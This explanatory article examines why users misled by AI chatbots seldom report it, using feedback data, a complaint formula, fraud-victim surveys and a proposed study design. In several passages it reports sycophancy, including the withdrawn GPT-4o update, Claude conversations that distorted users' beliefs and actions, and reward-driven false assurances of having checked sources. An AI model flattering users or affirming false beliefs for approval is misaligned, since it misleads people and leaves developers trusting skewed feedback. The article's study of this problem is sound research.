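# Shame, embarrassment and silence in user feedback on AI systems

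## What user feedback on AI systems records and how it is used

User feedback on an AI system is what users tell its developer about the answers they get. Companies that run chatbots and other assistants built on large language models collect it through buttons, forms and support messages. They use it to spot problems after a release, to compare versions of a model, and sometimes to train models. Only a small share of users send any feedback, and those who believe a false answer have no reason to complain until they learn it is false. Some who do learn this may still not report it, because they feel foolish or think a report isn't worth the effort. A developer can therefore receive few complaints about a model that misleads many people.

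### Feedback channels and what they store

A feedback channel is any way for users to tell a developer about an output. The most familiar is the pair of thumbs buttons under a chatbot's answer. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes the other channels in OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Clicking a thumb opened a comment box, but by 2024 a thumbs-down brought up ready-made categories instead. When a user asked for another answer to the same question, the interface prompted them to say whether it was better than, worse than or the same as the first. Sometimes it showed two answers side by side and prompted the user to pick one. Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, has a lighter channel. Users can press and hold an answer to attach a heart, the "Love Reaction", which Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*.

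Most people who give feedback use the quickest method. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that 76% had clicked a thumb, 63% had rated a regenerated answer and 29% had written a comment. They sought out people who had given feedback, so the percentages show how the methods compare but not how common feedback is among all users. Among respondents who had used none of the three, about 35% said they did not know they could, which was the most common explanation. Shame plays no part in that kind of silence, so any estimate of shame's effect on feedback has to account for users who don't know they can give it.

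The interface also did not let users change a rating after sending it. If someone gave a thumbs-up to a convincing falsehood and learned the truth a week later, the thumbs-up stayed in the data.

Thumbs data consists of stored thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and the conversations they refer to. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, which covers the consumer versions of its assistant Claude, the company stores the entire conversation related to a rating for up to five years. It removes the link to the user's identity before using the feedback, and does not combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. Anthropic also keeps data from bug reports for five years. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the whole conversation behind a rating even if the user has opted out of training. It may also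 use support conversations to improve its models if the user has left training switched on.

The developer gets a full transcript but very little about what happened next. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't show whether the answer was true, whether the user believed it, or what they did as a result. Removing the user's identity protects privacy, but it also keeps an analyst from connecting a thumbs-up in March with the same person's angry message in April. Users who want to report that a chatbot misled them about a debt or a rash have to hand over that conversation, which may deter some of them.

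### How many users rate

Published figures for user feedback are all low, though studies count different things. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examines nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who regularly used Cider Chat, Google's internal coding assistant. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) covers Asta, an assistant that finds and summarises scientific papers.

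| Product | Feedback | Share that received it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cider Chat | Thumbs up or down | About 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations | Nam and colleagues |
| Asta | Thumbs up or down | Under 2% of reports | *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* |
| Meta AI | Love Reaction | About 0.1% of messages | Han and colleagues |

Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to a lack of motivation, since people at work do not want to stop and rate answers. To get around this, they had a language model judge the mood of each follow-up prompt, reasoning that "this doesn't work" is a rating of the previous answer. This gave them a signal on about 8% of turns, more than thirteen times as many as the thumbs ratings did, and negative moods outnumbered positive ones by roughly seven to one. The method detects annoyed users who do not click, but the researchers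 acknowledge that it misses cases where a user is satisfied with an answer that is plausible but subtly incorrect.

### What developers do with the data

All three uses appear in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model that it withdrew within days. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy.)

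The simplest use of feedback is to monitor a model after release. OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend after a launch. Developers who monitor a model for months usually track the positivity rate, the share of rated conversations that received a thumbs-up. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports a positivity rate of 79.8% for Claude across 563,612 rated conversations. The rate was 75.7% in October 2024 and 83.6% in November 2025. The monthly samples were nearly the same size, so the totals do not show what share of users give ratings.

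Over the same period, they also flagged a larger share of rated conversations for a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They could not determine whether the models, the users or the mix of people who rate conversations had changed. Whatever the cause, approval rose along with this kind of risk, which is a problem for anyone who uses the positivity rate as a measure of safety.

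Developers also use feedback to choose between candidate models. In an A/B test, they give different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the responses. OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. Han and colleagues tested three versions of Meta's model, with at least a million prompts each. The version they had trained most strongly to attract Love Reactions received 28% more of them than the baseline. They also built a model that predicts Love Reactions before any live test. Its predictions for ten earlier versions correlated at 0.95 with the reactions users then gave. They recommend using it to decide which versions to release, alongside separate checks on safety and factual accuracy.

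Training is the most far-reaching use of feedback. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, each answer gets a score (the reward signal), and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score often comes from a preference model, a second model trained to predict which outputs people prefer. For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs data. Han and colleagues trained their preference model on a million examples from Meta AI, labelling an answer 1 if it had received a Love Reaction and 0 if it had not. Silence therefore counts as data, and an answer that misled its reader and received no Love Reaction gets the same 0 as one the reader liked but did not react to.

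Feedback can make a model more truthful where users notice falsehoods, but falsehoods that nobody reports remain a problem. Cooper and Zafiroglu point out that OpenAI used ChatGPT users' reports of non-factual answers, along with other labelled data, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less likely to make things up than GPT-3.5.

### Misled users, deception and ordinary error

A misled user is one who formed a false belief because of the model's output, whether or not the user knows it. The term describes the user's state of mind, whereas "error" describes a fault in the output. Code that will not run is an error, but it misleads hardly anyone because the failure shows at once. A summary of a drug trial that leaves out the side effects may mislead a patient even if every sentence in it is true.

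Model deception is narrower. It is output that creates false beliefs in users and that the model has learned to give because training rewarded it. The term does not imply conscious intent. For example, if people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that open with an assurance that the model has checked its sources, training on those ratings can produce a model that gives the assurance without having checked anything. By contrast, if a chatbot gives last year's closing time for a museum, the visitor who turns up late is a misled user, but this is ordinary error because no reward favoured the wrong time over the right one. Better data will fix the closing time but may not stop the false assurance.

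A thumbs-down can mean any of these cases, or that the answer was correct but the user did not like it.

### Shame and embarrassment

Shame is a painful judgement of oneself as foolish or bad, and a person can feel it without an audience. Embarrassment is discomfort at how one appears to a real or imagined audience. A person who paid a penalty because a chatbot invented a tax rule can feel ashamed while alone, and embarrassed when picturing an employee of the chatbot's company reading the conversation.

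People often use "shame" and "embarrassment" interchangeably, but the two need different remedies. A promise of anonymity removes the audience, so it should ease embarrassment if users know about the promise and believe it, but it does not reduce shame. Either feeling could keep a user from reporting, and so could indifference, which looks the same in the data. Fraud researchers have measured this kind of silence among scam victims, but whether their findings apply to AI users is untested.

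### Why the gaps in the data matter

User ratings are missing not at random, the statistician's term for data whose absence depends on the missing value itself. If users chose at random whether to rate, a low rating rate would matter little, because two per cent of a million conversations is 20,000 ratings, plenty for a good estimate. But if rich people refuse to answer an income survey, the average will be too low, even if the survey goes to ten times as many households. Similarly, developers want to hear about false beliefs, but the users who hold them don't report them because they think they are true.

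Sharma and colleagues looked for users whose beliefs or actions a conversation had actually distorted, but they could find a case only if the signs appeared in the transcript. A person who acted on bad advice and regretted it later might never come back to mention it, so the researchers treat their count as a probable lower bound.

### The complaint formula

The number of complaints about misleading answers is a product:

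complaints = conversations × rate of misleading × r × a × s

Here r is the recognition rate, the share of misled users who realise that the model misled them. The admission rate, a, is the share of those users who are willing to admit it to anyone. The submission rate, s, is the share of users willing to admit it who send a rating or report. Each rate applies only to the users who remain after the previous step, so multiplying the rates does not assume that the steps are independent. The formula counts one misled user per misleading conversation and leaves out complaints from users who wrongly think the model misled them.

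All the numbers that follow are invented. If 1% of one million conversations mislead the user, 10,000 users are misled. With r = 0.3, 3,000 of them realise it. With a = 0.6, 1,800 of those are willing to say so, and with s = 0.02, 36 complain. This value of s is close to the rating rates above, but those rates cover all users. People who know that a model misled them may be angrier than average and quicker to click, or they may be more reluctant. If an equally common failure were obvious, such as an answer that breaks off halfway, nearly everyone would notice it and nobody would mind admitting it.

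| Case (invented numbers) | Users affected | r | a | s | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading answers | 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 36 |
| Obvious failure | 10,000 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.02 | 190 |
| Misleading answers, harder to spot | 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 18 |

A team that ranks problems by complaints will put the obvious failure first, with five times as many complaints as the other. The last row shows a worse problem. Suppose a new version writes more fluently, so that half as many users notice it has misled them. Complaints fall from 36 to 18 and the developer's dashboard shows a 50% improvement, although the model misleads exactly as many people as before. A newspaper story that taught users what to look for could also double r, and complaints with it, without any change in the model.

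Some users who never realise they were misled are pleased with the conversation and rate it positively. If 2% of the 7,000 unaware users in the first row give a thumbs-up, the misleading conversations receive 140 positive ratings and 36 complaints, a positivity rate of about 80%. Halving r raises that rate to about 90%.

An A/B test gets round this only if r, a and s are the same for both versions. They then cancel out, and the ratio of complaints equals the ratio of misleading rates. But versions can differ in how convincing they are. A version that misleads 15,000 users, 15% of whom realise it, draws 27 complaints. It wins the test against the version in the first row, which misleads 10,000 users and draws 36 complaints.

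A developer also cannot work out from the number of complaints how many people the model misled. The same 36 complaints would arrive if it had misled only 1,800 people, all of whom realised it and were willing to say so. To distinguish that case from one in which the model misled 10,000, the developer needs values for r and a from a source other than the complaints.

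## Finding out whether silent users know they were misled

Users cannot feel ashamed of being misled by an answer until they find out it was false. A developer therefore needs to know roughly what share of misled users have found out (the recognition rate, r) before it can estimate how many might be keeping quiet out of shame.

The remedies differ too. Promising anonymity won't help a user who still believes that a cancelled train runs on Sundays. That user needs a correction, and the developer needs a way to find errors without waiting for complaints. Someone who worked out the mistake a month ago and would rather not discuss it no longer needs the correction. A developer that wrongly blames shame for users' silence may redesign its report form, see no rise in complaints and conclude that the model rarely misleads anyone.

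Fraud researchers face the same problem, and two US studies seem to conflict. In one, four in five people who had paid scammers said they had lost nothing to a scam. In the other, about three in four fraud victims said they were victims.

### AARP's return to people who had paid scammers

In April and May 2022, AARP, a US organisation for people aged 50 and over, resurveyed 890 people who had earlier reported spending money in various everyday situations. The situations were scams, but AARP had not called them that. When AARP this time asked about scams, 81% said they had not lost any money to one.

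The researchers offer three speculative explanations. People may not have known that the situations were scams, may have forgotten them, or may have been too embarrassed to admit to them, given how readily others blame victims.

Suppose three people bought a worthless pain-relief device. One still thinks it is working slowly, another has forgotten buying it, and the third knows it was a scam but does not want to say so. All three would answer no to AARP's question. To tell them apart, AARP would have had to remind each person of their earlier answer and ask what they now thought of the purchase. Even then, the embarrassed buyer could claim to have forgotten.

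If nobody forgot, the 19% who said yes equals r × a in the complaint formula, where r is the recognition rate and a is the admission rate. So r could be as low as 0.19, if everyone who knew admitted it, or as high as 1, if everyone knew and most hid it. AARP estimates that 20 million Americans may not be aware that they were scam victims, but that estimate holds only to the extent that victims said no because they didn't know, rather than because they had forgotten or were embarrassed.

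The design favours ignorance as the explanation for silence, because all 890 people had already disclosed the payment in the first survey. Someone who knew about the scam and felt ashamed had a reason to hide the payment, which would have excluded them from the second survey. The sample therefore probably contains a smaller share of ashamed victims than the population does.

The types of scam are weaker evidence of whether people knew they were misled. Charity scams, tax scams and "notario" scams, in which an unqualified person sells legal help to immigrants, were among the most common whether or not people acknowledged a loss. Pain-relief and romance scams reached the top five only among people who did not acknowledge one. It is hard to tell whether a pain treatment was fake, because pain comes and goes anyway. Romance scams are also hard to recognise, but they are embarrassing too, so people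 may have missed the scam or been too embarrassed to admit it.

Some of the 890 may also have been correct to answer "no" in 2022. A person can recognise a description of a bogus charity appeal because a genuine charity once approached them in the same way.

### The Supplemental Fraud Survey

Between October and December 2017, the US Bureau of Justice Statistics added questions about fraud to its National Crime Victimization Survey, a large household survey. The official bulletin, *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan, 2021), reports that about 1.25% of adults, or 3.0 million people, had lost money to one of seven types of fraud in the previous 12 months.

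Interviewers first asked screening questions to determine who counted as a victim. For products and services, they asked whether the person had paid for something that never arrived or that "turned out to be a SCAM". They then asked whether the person had got all the money back without filing a claim or taking legal action. Someone who answered yes to the first question and no to the second counted as a victim. Near the end of the interview, they asked each victim, "Do you think you were a victim of fraud?"

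*Assessing the Quality of the National Crime Victimization Survey Supplemental Fraud Survey* (Langton, Krebs and colleagues, 2023) is the research institute RTI International's review of the survey for the Bureau of Justice Statistics. It uses data from 66,229 respondents. An estimated 2.33 million of the 3.04 million victims, about 77%, believed the incident was fraud. The share varied widely by type of fraud.

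| Type of fraud | Victims who believed it was fraud |
|---|---|
| Fake government loan or grant | 93% |
| Computer repair services | 89% |
| Employment fraud (all kinds) | 83% |
| Products and services (all kinds) | 78% |
| Home or auto repairs | 73% |
| Bogus charity | 71% |
| Demand for unpaid taxes | 56% |

For medical billing fraud the figure was only 32%, but it comes from ten or fewer respondents.

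The rate probably varies because some frauds are easier for victims to discover. Someone promised a grant can see that it never arrived, but someone who pays an invented tax bill expects only that the demands will stop, and they may well stop. False answers from a chatbot differ in the same way. Someone who follows a recipe with the wrong oven temperature finds out when the food is burnt or undercooked, but someone given a confident explanation of why a friend has stopped calling may never learn whether it was true. A developer should therefore estimate r separately for different subjects.

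Langton and colleagues found that about 21% of victims reported the fraud to the police or any of five kinds of consumer agency. Even if all those reports came from victims who believed the incident was fraud, 73% of the victims who believed this did not report it, so a failure to recognize the fraud cannot explain their silence.

Many of these people did talk to someone. According to Morgan, 77% of victims told family or friends (coincidentally the same as the share who believed they had been defrauded), about 42% contacted the company's customer service, and 14% went to the police. Contacting the company is the closest parallel to AI feedback, because a chatbot's developer both supplies the answer and receives the complaint. But users get nothing in return for clicking a thumbs-down, unlike customers, who may get a refund if they complain.

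AARP's 2026 fraud awareness survey also found low rates of official reporting, with 25% of victims having told local police and 14% having told the FBI or the Federal Trade Commission.

People's accounts of their own reporting can also be wrong. The answers collected in 2017 imply that about 169,000 victims reported to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation, but its scam database received only about 31,000 reports that year. Langton and colleagues suggest that respondents may have confused organisations, and that some genuine complaints never went into the database. A developer that asks users whether they have ever reported a false answer should compare their answers with its own records.

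### Why the two surveys disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the screening questions. For employment fraud, interviewers asked whether people had paid for a job or business opportunity but "were tricked or lied to". For charity fraud, they asked about donations to a cause that the donor later learned or suspected was fake. Someone who still believes the charity is real answers no and is never asked about being a victim. The 77% therefore describes a group that excludes many of the people who did not know they had been deceived.

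Langton and colleagues call the screening questions "behaviorally specific" because they cover people's experiences without requiring them to define themselves as victims. They also avoid the word "fraud" and don't require proof that anyone meant to cheat the respondent. This makes reporting easier for people who know what happened but dislike the label, though it doesn't help people who don't know what happened.

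Both results could come from the same population. Suppose, using invented numbers, that scammers take money from 1,000 people. Of these, 190 realise it, and another 57 are waiting for goods that never came and blame the post. If an interviewer asks all 1,000 whether they lost money to a scam, 190 say yes and 810 (81%) say no. If the interviewer first asks who paid for something that never arrived or turned out to be a scam, 247 say yes, and 190 of them (77%) call themselves victims. The second result excludes the other 753.

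The Bureau had expected about 12% of respondents to be victims and found a tenth of that. Victims who did not recognise the fraud could account for part of the shortfall. Langton and colleagues also consider whether earlier surveys counted too much as fraud and whether people were less forthcoming in a survey about crime.

Questions that don't require respondents to know about the fraud can overcount victims. In a 2011 survey, the Federal Trade Commission asked whether people had paid anyone who promised to remove true but negative information from their credit record. A person can say yes without suspecting fraud. The survey found that 10.8% of adults were victims of fraud, but it counted as victims people who had paid for a business opportunity and earned less than half of what they had been led to expect, and some of them may not have worked at it.

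RTI saw the same fault when it tested draft questions for the Bureau in about 340 interviews. In the early rounds, many people said yes because an honest investment had lost money or because their fast food did not look like the picture. Such mistakes would inflate AARP's 81%, because people who had not been cheated would correctly deny it.

A "no" to a question about being a victim is poor evidence that someone doesn't know they were misled. In the charity results, everyone counted as a fraud victim had said that the charity turned out to be fake or that they suspected it was, yet about 30% of them then said they did not think they were victims of fraud. Some had only a suspicion. The median loss was $30, and others may have thought "victim of fraud" was too strong a term for that. Still others may have been embarrassed.

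Neither 19% nor 77% is a usable value of r for AI users. Fraud victims lose money, and a bank statement may alert them, but many people who believe a false answer lose nothing they would notice. The useful lesson is that researchers should find out what a person knows before asking what they call it.

### Recognition in rated Claude conversations

The closest evidence on AI comes from Sharma and colleagues' analysis of about half a million rated Claude conversations. A small language model filtered out the plainly technical ones, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest for the risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Where it graded the risk as moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the distortion had happened. The researchers then compared the share of positive ratings in each group with the share across all rated conversations.

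Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs had a higher positivity rate than the baseline. The rate was much lower when users had acted against their own values or when their value judgements had been distorted. Sharma and colleagues take the high ratings as a sign that people's view of reality can be distorted without their knowledge.

The researchers also describe such cases in a separate sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025. In about 50 conversations, users came to believe in things such as coordinated surveillance or a love interest's hidden feelings. They thanked Claude for opening their eyes, and some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended. In about 50 others, users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. These users often regretted it immediately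 and said things such as "it wasn't me".

The size of the gap in ratings between the groups is not very informative, however, because part of it comes from how the groups were defined. A conversation counted as one with an adopted false belief only if the user showed the belief openly, for example by telling Claude that it had completely changed their understanding. People who write that are likely to be grateful and to press thumbs-up. A conversation counted as one with a distorted action only if the user had acted on Claude's influence and also expressed regret, resentment or a recognition that the act was not their own, which makes a thumbs-down likely.

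The groups differ in more than whether users realized they had been misled. A man who regrets sending his ex-wife a scripted apology may be unhappy with what he did without having believed anything false, in which case he wasn't misled. The false-belief group also includes some users who had realized they were misled, because "I feel foolish for believing what you told me" was one of the statements that qualified. Without those users, the group's positivity rate might have been even higher.

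A better test would compare users who later learned that an answer was false with users who received the same answer and did not. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't allow this comparison, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated an accurate reply.

The data are even weaker evidence about shame. Everyone in the regretful group had told the chatbot about their regret, and some blamed themselves while doing so. Self-blame evidently does not silence everyone, at least when they are talking to a chatbot. But the analysis detects only users who expressed belief or regret. It misses users who know they were misled and keep quiet, the only group in which shame could be suppressing complaints.

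The trend over time is just as hard to interpret. Signs of adopted false beliefs became more common from about June 2025, reached roughly 1% of rated conversations by August and then partly declined. The share of ratings about software development fell while the share about personal subjects grew, but the risks also increased within personal subjects, so this shift cannot fully explain the trend. Sharma and colleagues note that as models improve, fewer people may send feedback about basic failures, so riskier conversations would make up a larger share of the feedback. Users may also have become more comfortable confiding in Claude. Either change could make expressed false beliefs more common in the ratings without any fall in r.

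The subjects of the December conversations give a better clue to whether users realize they were misled. Among conversations with at least a moderate risk of distorted belief, the most common subject was what another person thought or felt. The chatbot usually distorted belief by sycophantically agreeing with something the user already believed or suspected, and outright fabrication was rare. If a woman suspects that her colleagues are plotting against her and a chatbot tells her she is right, she hears no new claim that she might think to check, and she has no direct way to know what her colleagues think. Users probably realize they were misled less often in such cases than when a chatbot invents a phone number.

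### How users notice sycophancy

Some users notice when a chatbot agrees with them too readily. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied how users detect this in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*. They searched r/ChatGPT on Reddit for 73 terms related to sycophancy, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025, and read and coded the relevant discussions.

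Users described four ways of noticing. The simplest was the language, such as an answer that opens by calling an ordinary question "Beautiful" or "Perfect". Others relied on what they already knew. One person who used ChatGPT for a startup gave it bad business ideas and found that it supported them all. Some users compared its answers with those of other chatbots, a web search or a book. Others found contradictions in its answers when they asked the same question in a different way.

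Flattering language is the only one of these cues that users can see in the answer itself, and it is unreliable because a gushing reply may be correct and a dry one may be false. The other methods require existing knowledge, a second source or a second attempt. A person who asks one question about an unfamiliar illness and then closes the app has used none of them. So r should be higher among experts and people who check, and lowest where users depend most on the answer.

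Noshin and colleagues cannot provide a value for r, because people who never noticed a problem had no reason to post about it. Several of the comments they quote are about other people. One user writes that ChatGPT had "deluded people" into thinking they were geniuses, and another worries about people who lack social support. These users may have escaped the problem themselves, may not have noticed it in their own conversations, or may prefer not to mention it.

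The study also found users who recognise the flattery and want it, often because they are isolated or coping with trauma. These users have nothing to complain about or admit. Sharma and colleagues likewise instructed their classifier not to count users who know the praise is generic and enjoy it anyway. A developer would overestimate shame if it assumed that everyone who recognises the flattery and stays silent is ashamed.

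### A procedure for separating the two kinds of silence

The developer needs to find false answers itself and then ask the people who received them. This resembles a known-victim study, such as AARP's in 2011, except that the developer identifies people through its own fact-checks instead of fraud records. Ratings are a poor starting point because they leave out most users and because a developer may remove the user's identity from them, as Anthropic does. The developer can avoid both problems by recruiting a panel of users who agree in advance to let it read their conversations and contact them, although these users may be more careful than most.

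1. Draw a random sample of the panel's conversations and have people check the factual claims in them. Sort the false answers by how easily a user would find out, since r will differ between the groups.

2. Wait a few weeks, then ask the user about the subject without mentioning the old answer. If the chatbot said that a visa lasts 180 days and it lasts 90, ask how long the visa lasts. A user who says 180 has probably not found out.

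3. Show the user the original answer. Ask whether they remember it, whether they believed it, and whether they now think it was right. If they say it was wrong, ask when and how they learned that. Only discoveries made before the developer got in touch count towards r, because the questions themselves can raise suspicion.

4. Ask last whether the chatbot misled them and whether they told anyone. Check any report they mention against the developer's records.

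The answers sort users who sent no complaint as follows.

| What the user believes now | What they say about the original answer | Likely reason for silence |
|---|---|---|
| The false claim | It was right | Has not found out |
| The truth | Believed it, then learned it was wrong | Knows, and did not report |
| The truth | Never believed it | Was not misled |
| Not sure | Does not remember it | Forgot, or prefers not to say |

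An embarrassed user can still claim never to have believed the answer. The conversation sometimes shows that they did, for example if they went on to ask for help booking a 150-day stay.

An experiment can check the result without relying on what people say about themselves. The developer randomly divides a fresh set of users who received false answers into two halves. It invites one half to rate the old conversation, and sends the other half a correction before the same invitation.

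Suppose each half has 1,000 users, and 12 complain after the invitation alone and 60 after the correction. The first group's complaint rate is r × a × s. Everyone in the second group knows they were misled, so r is 1 and their complaint rate is a × s, the admission rate times the submission rate. Dividing 12 by 60 gives an r of 0.2 for the first group.

The calculation assumes that people are as willing to complain when the developer tells them about the error as when they discover it themselves. They may be more willing when told, because the developer has already admitted the fault. In that case, the true r is higher than 0.2. If the panel questions give a much higher value than 0.2, this difference is one possible cause.

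Both methods leave some people believing something false for longer than necessary. The developer should correct everyone as soon as it has their answers. It should exclude dangerous errors, such as a wrong dose of medicine, from the study and correct them at once.

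## Testing how much of the silence is due to shame

Some people realise that a chatbot misled them and never tell the developer. They may be ashamed, but they may also find reporting a chore, expect nothing to come of it or not know where to report. A developer who wants to hear from them needs to know why they stay silent, because an anonymous form, for example, won't help people who don't know where to find it.

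### Rival reasons and how to tell them apart

| Reason for silence | Pattern that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Shame and self-blame | Reports stay low even when they are anonymous, but rise when users learn that careful people made the same mistake |
| Embarrassment before others | Reports rise when the developer removes names, and are rarer on accounts an employer can see |
| Effort | A shorter form brings in more reports of every kind of fault, including obvious ones |
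| Belief that nothing will follow | Reports rise when users can get a refund or see that earlier reports led to a fix |
| Not knowing where to report | Reports rise after a reminder that the button exists, and complaints turn up elsewhere, such as on forums |
| Too small a loss | Reports rise with the size of the loss |
| Attachment to the deceiver | Silent users keep using the chatbot and defend it, and report only after they break with it |

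Some of these patterns overlap. For example, a shorter form takes less effort, but users also have to admit less when they fill it in. If cutting a form to one click brings in more reports of misleading answers but no more reports of answers that break off halfway, effort cannot be the explanation.

A larger loss gives a victim both more reason to report and more to be ashamed of. According to PYMNTS's *Scam Victims Stay Silent but Banks Pay the Price*, about 2% of US victims who lost less than $1,000 told the Federal Trade Commission, compared with 6.7% of those who lost more. This is consistent with people staying quiet because their losses are small. If shame grew with the loss and outweighed everything else, the reporting rate would have fallen. Shame could still be holding back some of the 93% of victims with larger losses who did not report. Most false answers from a chatbot cost the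 user far less than $1,000, so "it wasn't worth it" probably explains more of the silence among AI users than among fraud victims.

In the complaint formula, shame mainly lowers the admission rate, a, while effort and the other practical reasons lower the submission rate, s. Embarrassment can lower either. A man who tells his brother that a chatbot fooled him, but is too embarrassed to tell the company, counts as willing to admit it, so his silence lowers s. A developer therefore can't measure the full effect of shame and embarrassment by looking at a alone.

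### What fraud victims say

In March 2016, Harris Poll telephoned 1,005 US adults for the American Institute of CPAs, an accountants' association. According to AICPA's *Half of Americans Expect Identity Theft to Cause Them a Financial Loss*, 19% had been victims of investment fraud, and 59% of those victims had not reported it to the authorities. In April 2026, CFP Board, which certifies US financial planners, surveyed 1,218 Americans aged 25 to 64 about all kinds of financial fraud. According to its *Don't Fall for It* (2026), one victim in three had not contacted a bank, law enforcement or a government agency. Both surveys asked victims who had not reported the fraud why they hadn't.

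| Reason for not reporting | AICPA, 2016 | CFP Board, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blamed themselves | 41% | – |
| Embarrassed (CFP Board: "embarrassed or ashamed") | 18% | 25% |
| Did not know whom to contact | 25% | 38% |
| Loss too small | – | 31% |
| Feared retribution | – | 31% |
| Knew the fraudster | 27% | 10% |

Each column adds up to more than 100%, so people could give several reasons, and the 41% and 18% may include many of the same people. The samples are also small. AICPA's percentages describe roughly 110 people, so the 41% has a margin of error of about nine points. CFP Board does not report how many people its percentages describe, but its other figures imply about 100 at most.

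CFP Board's report states in one passage that a quarter of all victims stayed silent out of shame. CFP Board's press release (2026) clarifies that this is a quarter of those who did not report, or about 8% of all victims. By the same calculation, about 11% of victims in the AICPA poll were silent and embarrassed, and 24% were silent and blamed themselves.

In the AICPA poll, self-blame was more than twice as common as embarrassment. If the same is true of AI users, a promise of anonymity would address the less common problem. But people can blame themselves without feeling ashamed. An investor who thinks "I chose to put the money in" may conclude that there is no crime to report, and feel little pain about it. Victims of investment fraud are also more likely to blame themselves than victims of most other frauds, because they deliberately chose to risk money.

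Interviews show how hard it is to assign each person a single reason for staying silent. Button, Lewis and Tapley, in *A better deal for fraud victims*, describe interviews with UK victims in the summer of 2009, including 745 by telephone. Of those, 31 knew about the fraud but chose not to report it. Nine wrote the money off, six couldn't think whom to tell or thought no agency would be interested, and four saw no point. Only three said they were too embarrassed by their own actions. Three others just wanted to forget about it, which may or may not have been due to shame.

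In separate face-to-face interviews, some victims gave more than one reason for not reporting the fraud. Brian, who had paid a bogus horse-racing tipster, expected nothing to come of reporting it ("What could they do?") and was embarrassed, imagining the police saying "well who's the fool?" Archie, who lost money in an investment fraud, said he wouldn't know where to go, but he also spoke of "feeling very stupid". Unlike Brian, he wasn't thinking about how others would see him. The interviews can't show whether either man would have reported the fraud if he had felt less foolish or had known whom to call.

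The study probably undercounts shame. Button and colleagues got the victims' names from official agencies, so the police or another body had eventually found even the victims who did not report. Just over a third of the nearly 2,000 people on the lists agreed to an interview, and those who felt most ashamed had the strongest reason to refuse.

### The 3% who told AARP they had kept quiet

In AARP's 2026 survey of 1,696 US adults, 38% said they had experienced fraud. Of these, 73% had contacted their financial institution, 43% had warned family or friends, and only 3% had kept it to themselves. Taken at face value, this means *a* is about 0.97 and there is almost no silence for shame to explain.

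However, AARP appears to have asked people what they did after a fraud only if they had said they experienced one. Someone who hides a scam from their family may well hide it from a survey too, and AARP would then count them as never having experienced fraud.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people know a scammer cheated them and 300 of them have told nobody. In a survey, 280 of those 300 say they have never experienced fraud. The other 20 admit it, as do all 700 who had already told someone. The survey therefore shows that 20 of 720 victims, or 2.8%, had told nobody, although the true share is 30%. The correct value of a is 0.7.

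The type of fraud matters too. AARP's definition covers stolen information as well as stolen money. Someone whose card number was stolen has little to be ashamed of and must call the bank to get the money back. Chatbot users have no similar need to contact the developer.

In the same survey, only 3% said that fraud victims "should have known better". Victims may therefore face less ridicule than they fear, although respondents may have given the kind answer to look good (social desirability bias). People can also judge themselves more harshly than they judge strangers, which would fit the 41% in the AICPA poll.

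The AICPA and CFP Board surveys have the same weakness, since they too could ask only people who admitted to being victims. Surveys could also overstate the role of embarrassment, since some people may say they were embarrassed because it sounds better than saying they couldn't be bothered.

### Why shame may matter less in AI feedback

A fraud victim who calls the bank has to explain to another person how they came to send the money. A user can give a thumbs-down with one click, without any acquaintance seeing it and without admitting that they believed the answer. Shame should therefore suppress written reports more than thumbs-down clicks, and a developer could look for this difference in its own data.

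People also tend to disclose more to machines than to other people, though the effect depends on how human the machine seems. *The Effect of Anticipated Embarrassment on the Preference for Using Chatbots* (Sengupta, Chatterjee and Parker, 2021) cites an experiment in which people were more willing to give bank details to a machine-like chatbot than to a human-like one. In the paper's own experiments, people were less willing to ask a human-like chatbot called Emma for help when shopping for an embarrassing product than for an ordinary one. The researchers propose that a chatbot feels like company. If they are right, a plain button may suit an embarrassed user better than a chatbot that asks sympathetically what went wrong. The experiments predate today's chatbots and measured what people said they would do.

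Users who explain why they give little feedback tend to mention practical obstacles. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 users of AI assistants. Eleven were experienced users who worked at technology companies or universities and used the assistants for complex tasks. The other five were inexperienced users, including schoolteachers and retired people, who mostly asked everyday questions. Several of the experienced users said they found it hard to explain what was wrong with an answer, and one said they usually just asked again "out of sheer laziness". Four of the five inexperienced users had not known they could give feedback. Cooper and Zafiroglu similarly found that ignorance was the most common explanation among people who gave no feedback.

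The researchers identified four barriers to good feedback: the assistant loses track of the task, its answers are hard to verify, users struggle to say what is wrong, and the assistant or the user gives too much or too little information. They did not list shame. But the interviews covered failed conversations in general, and most of the feedback discussed was corrections typed into the chat. The researchers also sorted the answers using Grice's maxims, which are rules for cooperative conversation that cover relevance, truth, clarity and the right amount of information. These maxims don't cover shame, so its absence from the results is only weak evidence that it plays little part in users' silence. Still, some participants freely admitted to carelessness, such as pasting in an answer without thinking, which suggests they were not hiding everything unflattering.

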